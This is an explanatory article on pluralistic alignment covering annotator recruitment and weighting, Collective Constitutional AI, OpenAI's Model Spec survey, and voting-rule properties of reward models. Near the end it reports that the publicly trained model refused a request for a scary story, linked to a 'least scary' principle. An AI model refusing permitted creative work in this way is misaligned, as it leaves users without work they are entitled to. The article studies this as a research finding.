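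To see how common the problem is, the Community Alignment study surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples matched to each country's population. Respondents chose among prepared answers to everyday prompts. The answers varied along two dimensions from research on world values: traditional against secular-rational, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of respondents. Four answers drawn at random from one model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models.

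Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", rather than drawing each one independently. At least one traditional answer then appeared 60% of the time. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

They also tested whether negatively correlated candidates made preferences easier to learn. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o label whichever response was more traditional, trained a small Llama model on those labels with Direct Preference Optimization, and had GPT-4o compare it with the original model. With independently sampled candidates, the trained model won 49% of comparisons, no better than chance. It won 56% with PRISM's original candidates, which came from 21 different models, and 81% with negatively correlated candidates from a single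 model. The test shows that the candidates limit what training can pick up, but because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, it doesn't show that real annotators' preferences are equally easy to learn.

For Community Alignment, a labelling vendor recruited annotators in the same five countries in 2025 and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators used a mix of set prompts and their own, and judged the responses by personal opinion, without a rubric. Each opening prompt came with four responses from a single Llama model, three negatively correlated and one ordinary.

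The new sampling has two drawbacks. A response's Borda score depends on the other responses in the pool, so including more unusual answers can change the ranking of the usual ones. Which values count as diverse also depends on the model that generates the responses. It may produce a religious answer and a secular one but leave out a difference that matters more to the people concerned.

### Five answers to who should count

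Neither dataset settles whose preferences a model should follow. Paid annotators are practical because a developer can train them, check their work and pay them to read long answers that few volunteers would finish. But they weren't chosen to represent the public, and Kirk and colleagues warn that their incentives may differ from other people's.

Users have a stronger claim to be asked, because the replies affect them. Zhang and colleagues therefore aimed to recruit people who matched each country's generative AI users, rather than all its adults. This leaves out anyone already put off by the product. Users may also want things that harm them or others. Kirk and colleagues mention people who prefer human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm, and ask whether some feedback should count as illegitimate.

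The case for asking citizens is that chatbots also affect people who don't use them. If millions of people learn about an election from the same model, those who never use it still have a stake in whether its account is fair. Some developers have held public consultations on such questions. But most citizens have no view on how a model should format a spreadsheet, so asking them would only add noise.

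Non-users can also be affected more directly. A tenant may receive an eviction letter that her landlord wrote with a chatbot, but only the landlord rates the chatbot's output. No vendor has a list of such people, though for some tasks a developer can identify the group at risk. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) points out that most annotators may miss coded insults that members of the targeted minority recognise. The minority annotators' labels then deserve attention both because they know something the others don't and because they bear the harm. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) likewise warns that annotators unfamiliar with a subject can bias the majority label.

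Experts also know more, but about a narrower question. A pharmacist can tell which of two doses is correct, but her training gives her less authority over how bluntly a chatbot should discuss a poor prognosis. So the best panel probably depends on the prompt, with experts judging facts, users judging style, and a wider public judging answers that shape shared institutions.

After choosing whom to ask, a developer must decide whether to give everyone's judgements equal weight. With equal weights, nobody has to trust the developer's opinion of whose views matter, and a developer who is free to choose the weights can often choose the result. The argument for unequal weights is that some people have more at stake than others, as with the grant information in the college chatbot example. Weighting by stakes would keep that information in, but it would also give everyone a reason to claim that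 their stake is high.

Weights that correct a skewed sample are less controversial, because they restore an equal say. In the earlier example, the two groups of users were equal in size, but 80% of annotators came from the first. Multiplying the first group's labels by 0.625 and the second group's by 2.5 makes the totals equal, but it reduces precision. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 1,000 labels weighted this way carry about as much information as 640 from a balanced pool.

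### Careless annotators and dissenting ones

Some annotators click at random, and their labels pull results towards an even split. If a fifth of the annotators do this, a true 70–30 preference appears as 66–34. The obvious remedy is to remove people who often disagree with the other annotators.

That remedy can also remove minorities. Suppose all annotators agree on half the prompts, and on the other half 80% hold one view and 20% the opposite. Members of the majority agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 90% of the time, members of the minority about 60%, and someone clicking at random 50%. A cut-off at 65% removes the careless annotators and the whole minority. If every prompt is disputed, the minority's agreement falls to 20%, and a cut-off would remove them before anyone who clicks at random.

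*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that standard agreement statistics encourage dropping divergent annotators, because doing so raises the score. Majority votes can also hide divergent judgements. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge safety, and found that most groups consistently considered unsafe some content that was labelled safe by majority vote. AI judges that stand in for annotators face the same problem. When *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated two groups of annotators, a judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed a test of agreement with the pool.

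Screening can instead test for carelessness with questions that have only one sensible answer. In the training phase of Community Alignment, some tasks paired one relevant response with irrelevant ones, such as a joke in reply to a request for a school essay. Annotators who failed twice had to leave. Auditors also read people's explanations of their choices, and over the whole project the team removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. These checks test effort rather than opinion. However, the explanations had to be in English, which may have counted against people who write it poorly.

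Keeping dissenters in the data doesn't ensure that a model learns their views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 datasets. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. They were not significantly worse for annotators who supplied fewer labels, so simply collecting more labels from each dissenter may not help much. But the study is correlational, its tasks mostly involve rating short texts, and its measure of disagreement doesn't distinguish careless annotators from people with unusual views.

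### More people or more labels from each

A developer with a fixed budget can ask many people a little or a few people a lot. Suppose it wants to know how often the public prefers frank answers to cautious ones, and it asks $n$ people for $k$ labels each. The variance of its estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much people differ from each other and $\sigma_w^2$ how inconsistent each person is. Extra labels per person reduce only the second term. If half the public always prefers frank answers and half never does, 10,000 people with one label each give a typical error of half a percentage point. With 100 people and 100 labels each, the error is five points, because each person keeps repeating the same answer. By the same arithmetic, a pool of 115 annotators has a typical error of nearly five points on such a question, even with 169,352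 labels.

Other considerations favour more labels per person. Recruiting annotators costs money before they produce any usable labels, and in Community Alignment each had to complete ten training tasks first. If recruiting one annotator costs as much as 100 labels, and people differ from each other about as much as they contradict themselves, the best choice is to collect ten labels from each person. A developer that wants to personalise a model, or to find groups with shared preferences, needs even more labels per person.

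Asking several people about the same prompt uses up labels too. Ten annotators per prompt is a lot for these datasets, but if the public prefers one of two responses by 60 to 40, ten randomly chosen people will still split evenly or favour the less popular one 37% of the time. A developer therefore has to rely on the reward model to generalise from patterns across prompts.

### What a random sample guarantees

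Qiu (2024) gives a theory of that kind of generalisation in *Representative Social Choice*. In the simplest version, every issue has two outcomes. The developer draws issues at random, weighted by importance, and records which outcome a randomly drawn person prefers on each. It then picks one complete set of decisions from a limited class $\mathcal{C}$, such as those that a certain kind of model can represent. The value of a set of decisions is the probability that it matches a random person's preference on a random issue.

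The main result concerns how far this value can differ between the sample and the population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two are within $\epsilon$ of each other for every option in $\mathcal{C}$ at once, provided that the number of labels is at least

$$\frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})\left(\log \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})+\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

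Here $c$ is a constant, and the VC dimension $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{C})$ is the largest number of issues on which the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions. A more flexible class needs more labels, because it can fit the quirks of the people sampled. With a large enough sample, majority vote comes within $2\epsilon$ of the best option available. With three or more outcomes per issue, Qiu proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for this setting, so a better sample doesn't remove the conflict between conditions.

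The formula doesn't include the population's size, so a sample that is large enough for a city is also large enough for a continent, if the draws are random and the class of decisions is the same. In practice the draws are not random, since vendors recruit whoever signs up. The bound is also much too loose to tell a developer how many labels to buy for a reward model with billions of parameters. Finally, the bound concerns average agreement. If the same 80% of people outvote the same 20% on every issue, the best set of decisions has a value of 0.8, and a large sample would very reliably lead to those decisions even though the minority never gets its way.

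### Buying human labels where simulation fails

Developers can save money by having a language model read a person's profile and guess which response she would prefer. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, which collects a limited number of human labels where they would improve the data most, and lets a developer decide for whom improvement matters more.

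The method gives each person $i$ a quality score $U_i$, equal to one minus the average squared error of the simulated labels. A human label counts as free of error. At each step, the method buys the label with the largest expected gain in welfare, which is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error of the simulator on person $i$'s answer to prompt $j$, $M$ is the number of prompts, $w_i$ is a fixed weight for the person, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Setting $\rho$ below 1 gives priority to people whom the simulator currently imitates badly. In the experiments $\varepsilon$ was 0.5. With $\rho=-5$, a person with a quality score of 0.75 gets about twice the priority of someone with 0.90, so imitating a person badly counts for about as much as doubling her weight.

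Ding and colleagues tested the method on collections of invented people with synthetic preferences and obtained 20% of the labels. The priority setting in the table gives double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people and sets $\rho$ to −5. The table's figures are for the collection labelled Africa.

| Labels bought | Average quality | Worst-served tenth | Designated tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
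| None | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| 20%, at random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| 20%, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| 20%, priority setting | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The designated group gained four points, with little loss in the average. The worst-served tenth did slightly worse, even though a negative $\rho$ is meant to protect them, because the designated group took up more of the budget. Models trained on data from the priority setting achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have given.

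Choosing labels well clearly helped, but changing whom to favour had little effect on the trained model. On the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied these priorities before training, no measure of quality for the people in the training data changed by more than 0.13 percentage points. A fairer allocation of labels may therefore do little for the people it favours when a single model learns from everyone.

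The method also has trouble detecting mistakes that language models share, because it estimates the simulator's error from the predictions of three other models. Suppose the simulator is 90% sure that someone prefers response A, but she prefers B. The squared error is 0.81. If the other models also give A a 90% chance, the method estimates an error of only 0.09 and will probably use the label elsewhere. If they give A a 20% chance, it estimates 0.65. Since Zhang and colleagues found 21 models leaning the same way on basic values, shared mistakes seem likely for the very people the method is supposed to help. The main tests can't show whether this happens, because they used invented people with synthetic preferences.

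### How representative is enough

Developers usually check a sample against a census, but matching a few categories can leave others badly skewed. Community Alignment has a US subset of 350 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. About 34% call themselves left-leaning and just under 15% right-leaning, a slightly wider gap than before the balancing. Only 9% have no education beyond secondary school. Zhang and colleagues say the balanced subsets shouldn't be treated as fully representative. Their survey found much more variation in values within countries than between them, so adding countries won't necessarily add missing views.

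A better standard would count a sample as representative enough for a given use if another sample drawn the same way would lead to nearly the same model, both on average and for each group the developer has decided to protect. The panels in PRISM are a simpler version of this test. Training a new model for each panel would take far more computation.

Estimating how a group divides on one question to within five percentage points takes about 385 of its members. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need more than 19,000 people to include that many. It is cheaper to recruit extra members of the group and give each of them less weight in the overall result, but someone has to name the group in advance. Sampling repeatedly from the same platform also can't reveal who is missing from every sample. In Community Alignment, people over 55 often needed a video call to get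 through the labelling software, and anyone without basic English could not take part.

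## Public votes on principles: Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec survey

A developer can ask people which principles a model should follow, then train it on the ones they support. This makes the rules explicit, whereas annotators who compare responses don't say which rule they are applying. A few dozen principles can also cover millions of prompts that nobody has labelled. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of crowd workers. But somebody still has to apply the principles to actual responses, and people who agree on a principle may disagree about what it requires.

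### Making a public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe it was the first language model trained this way.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which its tools didn't cover. Participants also had to have recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already paying attention to generative AI. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but that is a much weaker requirement than having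 recently read about generative AI and discussed it.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool for finding agreement in large groups. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The team supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

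The team then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. Some of these decisions required judgement. For example, the team removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. Some AI agents can now send emails, so a similar consultation today would probably have to put that statement to the vote.

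### Support in every opinion group

To choose among the 275 statements, the team used a score that Polis calls group-informed consensus and Huang and colleagues call group-aware consensus. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together, then divides them into clusters. Here it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people (which add up to more than the 1,002 participants reported). The score of a statement $s$ is the product, over all groups $g$, of the estimated chance that a member of the group agrees with it:

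$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Suppose group A contains 65% of participants and group B the other 35%.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 65% | 88% | 0.65 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

X has more supporters, but Y scores higher because it does well in both groups. The cut-off in the experiment was 0.723, so only Y would have entered the constitution. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, and the cut-off was simply the score at which it stopped. It chose 95 to match Anthropic's existing constitution, partly because training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length.

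The process required much broader agreement than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls it a kind of majority rule. With two groups and a cut-off of 0.723, every selected statement needed the agreement of at least 72% of each group, and about 85% if support was equal in both. A "pass" vote also counted against a statement. If 80% of each group agreed and the other 20% were unsure, the statement would score 0.64 and fail even though nobody disagreed.

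The score protects a minority only if the software detects it as a group. Suppose 5% of participants strongly oppose a statement, everyone else supports it, and all the opponents are in group B. They make up 14% of that group, so the score is 0.86 and the statement passes easily. The score also depends on the number of groups. With five groups instead of two, a statement with equal support in every group would need 94% support to reach the same cut-off.

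A good number of statements probably also got in or missed out by chance. Each statement received about 140 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. If 85% of each group agreed with a statement, its score would have a typical error of about 0.05, and the median score of 0.70 was close to the cut-off. Still, the vote needed far fewer judgements than a dataset like Community Alignment.

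Participants agreed on most statements. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when agreement and disagreement are equal, and the median statement scored 0.25. But the constitution left out the main disputes, because a statement needed enough support in both groups to be selected. This excluded both a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights and an opposing one that put personal responsibility and liberty first. A model trained on this constitution will still get prompts that raise this conflict, but will have no guidance from the vote on how to answer them.

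The public constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad behaviour to avoid. Four of Anthropic's principles were about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. Participants could vote for respecting non-Western perspectives, but no such principle appears in the public constitution. That isn't surprising in a vote of US adults, but people in other countries would also use a chatbot trained on the result.

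### From statements to a trained model

Constitutional AI uses principles phrased as instructions for choosing between two responses, so the team merged similar statements and rewrote them by hand into 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Some principles are quite specific, such as one about asking for clarification when a question is unclear, but others give almost no guidance, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities".

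In the standard method, a language model labels each pair of responses using one principle drawn at random, and a reward model learns from all the labels together. The principles thus act much like 75 annotators with one vote each, and training the reward model resolves conflicts between them as it does between people. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates because repeating an idea would have given it extra weight. However, they didn't weight the principles by importance, so "Choose the response that is more convenient" counts as much as the principle against threatening or eradicating humanity.

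To test the effect of the public constitution, the team trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's standard constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback data on helpfulness. Annotators then compared the models' responses in conversation. The Elo scores in the table summarise how often each model won, with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, set at zero.

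| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and only barely. A gap of 22 points means one model wins about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this row harmlessness in the text but "harmfulness" in the table, so it isn't entirely clear which model did better.

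The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with the largest improvement on disability. The test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. On political opinions, the public model matched the survey answers of every US political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model refused to take a side more often, which a public that voted for impartiality might want.

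These results show that a public constitution can produce a competent model with somewhat different behaviour. The team did not ask participants to compare the two models, so the results don't establish whether the public got the model it wanted. The team also did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models follow specific principles.

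### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI worked in the opposite direction, inferring rules from judgements of responses. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) presented a full exercise, from collecting opinions to changing the document.

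OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the US, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, three written to represent different realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. They also explained their rankings and scored a list of criteria.

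Participants didn't review the Spec itself, so OpenAI looked for disagreement with it by instructing a model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same four responses by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

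An average of 80% is hard to interpret. If participants split 80–20 on every question, a ranker that always matched the majority would score 80%, and no ranker could do better. But a ranker that differed from a unanimous public on one question in five would also score 80%. OpenAI also warns that the ranker was trained on human preference data, which probably influences how it interprets the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the document.

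OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants would want models to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response if the survey grew much larger.

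The proposals then went through internal review, where OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. A vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), describes three outcomes:

- Adopted: a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or topic, provided that it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
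- Deferred: erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it and OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but the company wanted more research and product work first.
- Rejected: more political content tailored to particular audiences. Many participants favoured it, but OpenAI cited the risk of large-scale individual targeting.

OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the company as investing in public feedback mechanisms like this one, which is a statement of intent rather than a second consultation.

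### Interpretation, organised groups and the last word

Principles that are each popular on their own can conflict when a model applies them together. The public constitution favours responses that show good manners "in every scenario", but also responses that go along with the conversation "without filter". Huang and colleagues considered each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

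Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this freedom to the discretion of judges, who must use their own judgement when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. They measured how human annotators and models exercised such discretion in safety datasets, and found that models trained on the data interpreted and applied the principles differently from the annotators. A public vote therefore leaves much of the model's behaviour undecided, and a developer could change that behaviour without changing the constitution, by changing the model that applies the principles.

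Both exercises recruited their participants, which made it hard for campaigners to take over. An open consultation would lack this protection. The group-based score makes it difficult for an organised group to force a statement through, because the statement also needs support from the other groups, but blocking a statement is much easier. Suppose 1,000 people form two groups, and 90% of each agree with a statement, for a score of 0.81. Then 100 campaigners join and vote so differently that the software puts them in a third group. If only 2% of them agree, the score falls to 0.016. Because the formula ignores group size, about 9% of participants have blocked a statement that 90% of the others support. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

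Even with an honest vote, the developer makes the final decision, and there are reasonable arguments for this. OpenAI points out that its participants gave their preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily considering wider social effects. A tailored political message may seem harmless on its own, for example, but millions of them would not be. But a company that reviews proposals privately can also accept only the ones that suit it. In the three cases above, OpenAI clarified an existing permission, postponed something it already intended to do and kept a restriction that many participants disliked, so none of them clearly shows the public changing the company's mind.

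### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that combining preferences is the wrong goal. A preference leaves out the values behind it, and people may hold values that they can't compare on a single scale. A person's preference for a response also doesn't show that a model should give it. The paper proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. A court interpreter, for example, should translate accurately for both sides, even if each side would prefer a more flattering version of its own testimony.

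But negotiators also have preferences, about norms if not about responses. Someone has to decide who takes part and what happens if the negotiators can't agree. With three or more candidate norms, majority preferences can form cycles, as in any other vote. Negotiation may also favour people who are articulate, organised or able to hold out longer.

People can agree on a rule even when they disagree about the results they want. Two supporters of rival parties may each prefer a chatbot that favours their own side, yet both accept an impartial one because the alternative might favour the other. They would disagree when comparing responses but agree when voting on principles. This is a good reason to ask people about principles, though a rule is still needed to combine the answers. Neither exercise involved negotiation, however. Participants in the Polis vote could propose statements but not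 discuss them, and OpenAI's participants each ranked responses alone.

### Does agreement on principles predict agreement on outputs?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a general principle but not on how to implement it. Their own examples suggest that the gap between principle and implementation can be wide. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. They link the refusal to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". The people who voted for the original statement may have meant that an AI shouldn't frighten its users, which is compatible with telling a scary story on request.

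In the second example, the researchers asked each model whether it could learn new things. The public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, while the standard model correctly said that its knowledge didn't change during use. Huang and colleagues link the public model's answer to a principle favouring the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Participants probably wanted an AI that improves, but the rewritten principle rewards responses that merely claim improvement. The constitution also contained several principles about telling the truth, but they didn't prevent the mistake. The researchers designed these prompts to bring out differences between the two models, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

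Researchers could test this directly by taking a principle that passed the vote, such as impartiality, and asking its supporters which of two responses follows it better. If two randomly chosen supporters agreed 90% of the time, a developer could learn a lot from the vote about how the model should behave. If they agreed 55% of the time, most of the decisions would be left to the model that applied the principle. OpenAI has published its survey data, in which participants ranked responses and scored written criteria for the same prompts, so researchers may already be able to run a limited version of this test.

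## Voting rules inside a trainable reward model

Whether people vote on principles or on responses, their votes usually become training labels for a reward model, which must also score responses that nobody voted on. It can do this because it computes every score from the same parameters. But sharing parameters also prevents the model from freely setting each response's score to match a voting rule. As a result, Bradley–Terry training can lose some of the Borda count's good properties.

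### Linear social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study this problem in a simple setting that they call linear social choice. Each response $y$ has a known list of numerical features $\phi(y)$, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(y)=\theta_1\phi_1(y)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(y)$$

Training can change only the weights $\theta$. Each annotator also has her own weights and ranks responses by the weighted sums of their features. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this matches one way of building a reward model, in which developers remove the last layer of a language model, use the remaining layers' outputs as features, and train a single new layer on top. Many developers train the features too, so the linear setting is a simplification.

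When a reward model scores all responses with the same weights, some rankings are impossible. Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example with three features. Suppose three responses have features (20, 0, 0), (0, 20, 0) and (0, 10, 10). Ranking them in that order requires the first weight to be larger than the second, and the second larger than the third. A response with features (1, 0, 0) must then score above one with (0, 0, 1), regardless of which one annotators prefer. A voting rule may therefore pick a ranking that the reward model cannot produce.

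Ge and colleagues consider every training method that minimises a loss of the form

$$\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big)$$

where $n_{a\succ b}$ is the number of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The function $\ell$ must be convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex, and a tie must not already give the lowest possible loss. The Bradley–Terry loss, $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, qualifies, as do most of its common substitutes. They prove that for any such loss there are responses $a$ and $b$ and a group of annotators such that every annotator prefers $a$, yet the fitted model scores $b$ higher. This violates unanimity, which the Borda count always satisfies.

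The same losses also fail pairwise majority consistency. If the majority preferences form a ranking that the model can represent, this condition requires the model to produce that ranking. Both failures can occur even when every annotator ranks every response and each annotator's ranking is linear, so that the model can represent it.

### How a unanimous preference gets reversed

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the original counterexample from six responses to four, and the example below uses the same idea. Four answers to a medical question differ in thoroughness and simplicity. Seventy percent of the annotators care only about thoroughness, and the other 30% care only about simplicity. Every annotator compares every pair. The last column shows the rewards from a Bradley–Terry fit, with A's reward set to zero.

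| Response | Thoroughness | Simplicity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1.07 |
| D | 0.1 | 3.1 | −0.02 |

D is better than A on both features, so every annotator prefers it, but the model scores D slightly lower. The fitted weights are about 0.05 for thoroughness and −0.25 for simplicity, even though no annotator dislikes simplicity.

The negative weight on simplicity comes from the other comparisons. Annotators preferred C to B, B to A and C to A by 70–30 each time, so the loss favours reward gaps of similar size. Thoroughness alone would make the gaps uneven, because C is 5 units more thorough than B, while B is only 1 unit more thorough than A. Simplicity drops by 2 from A to B and by 1 from B to C, so penalising it makes the gaps more even. The comparison of D with A favours positive weights, but it has hardly any effect because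 the two responses differ so little. Weights of 1 on both features would put D only 0.2 ahead of A, which would reduce the loss on that comparison from 0.70 to 0.60 but worsen the fit to all the others.

Hollender and Kraiczy describe the weights as a limited budget. When annotators disagree, training penalises a large gap in reward because it contradicts some of them very confidently, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons that are common, or between responses with very different features, then have the most influence on how training sets the weights. Disputed preferences between very different responses can override a unanimous preference between two similar ones.

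### Leximax Copeland

One possible remedy is to take a majority vote on each pair before training, as many prominent deployments do. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency, but they also prove that no rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair can guarantee unanimity in the linear setting.

The proof uses nine responses and five annotators. One response beats each of the others by a majority, but its features lie in the middle of the rest, so no weights can rank it first and the model has to place another response above it. Whichever response that is, the majority results are consistent with all five annotators ranking it below the majority winner.

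Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that also uses the unanimous preferences, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (another name for unanimity). It works as follows:

1. Give each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses that it beats by a majority.
2. Require every response to rank above any response that all annotators like less.
3. Among the responses that some set of weights could rank first under these constraints, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
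4. Fix that position and fill second place in the same way, then third, until the ranking is complete.

A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, can check whether suitable weights exist by requiring each response to score at least 1 more than every response ranked below it. In the medical example, the Copeland scores give the order C, B, D, A. Weights of 1 on thoroughness and 0 on simplicity produce this order, so the rule returns it, putting D back above A.

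The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. If a majority of annotators rank one response first, the rule does too, and raising the winning response in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose. The rule fails separability, which requires that if it produces the same ranking for two groups of annotators, it also produces that ranking for the combined group.

The rule needs to know the majority winner of each pair and which preferences are unanimous. Complete rankings from each annotator would supply this, but real datasets contain only a few comparisons per person. With one label per pair, as in much training data, every label looks unanimous. The rule would treat them all as binding, and because people disagree, soon no weights would satisfy them all. More labels help only gradually. If 74% of the public prefer a response, ten randomly chosen people will all prefer it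 about 5% of the time. Conversely, if each of 100 annotators misclicks 2% of the time, a truly unanimous preference will look unanimous only 13% of the time.

Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing information by sampling, or fitting weights to each annotator's answers and using those weights to infer her full ranking. Computation would also be a problem at scale, because the number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of responses. Ranking 20 responses takes at most about 200 programs, but ranking 100,000 could take some five billion. The rule also returns only a ranking, while policy training depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. It respects unanimous preferences but otherwise follows majorities, so the 30% who care about simplicity have even less influence than under the Borda count.

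### Voting rules as loss functions

A loss function that imitates a better voting rule would be easier to use, because developers could keep their existing training methods. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses for two such rules. One imitates the Copeland rule. The other imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. For a pair in which the annotator preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the Kemeny version is

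$$\sigma\left(-\frac{r(y^+)-r(y^-)}{\tau}\right)$$

As $\tau$ shrinks, this loss approaches 1 if the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so the total approaches the number of contradicted labels. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the penalty for a wrong order keeps growing with the gap in reward. In the medical example, a small enough $\tau$ would give the order C, B, D, A, which contradicts the fewest labels.

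The theorem about convex losses doesn't apply to the Kemeny loss, which isn't convex. But Ge and colleagues prove separately, with an example of 20 responses and six annotators, that the Kemeny rule can also violate unanimity when restricted to linear rewards. A table in *Differential Voting* incorrectly lists this restricted rule as satisfying unanimity, a property that the classical Kemeny rule has.

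An and colleagues tested their losses on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives. The Kemeny loss gave rankings much closer to the true Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did, and the Copeland loss reliably found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority. However, each alternative had its own free score, so the tests left out the shared parameters that cause the problem. Training may also be harder, because the Kemeny loss is nearly flat when the model is confidently wrong about a pair, which leaves almost no signal to correct the mistake.

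### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the annotators are linear but the reward model is more flexible. This holds for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and a limit on the size of their parameters. Both proofs cover a broad class of strictly convex losses, including Bradley–Terry.

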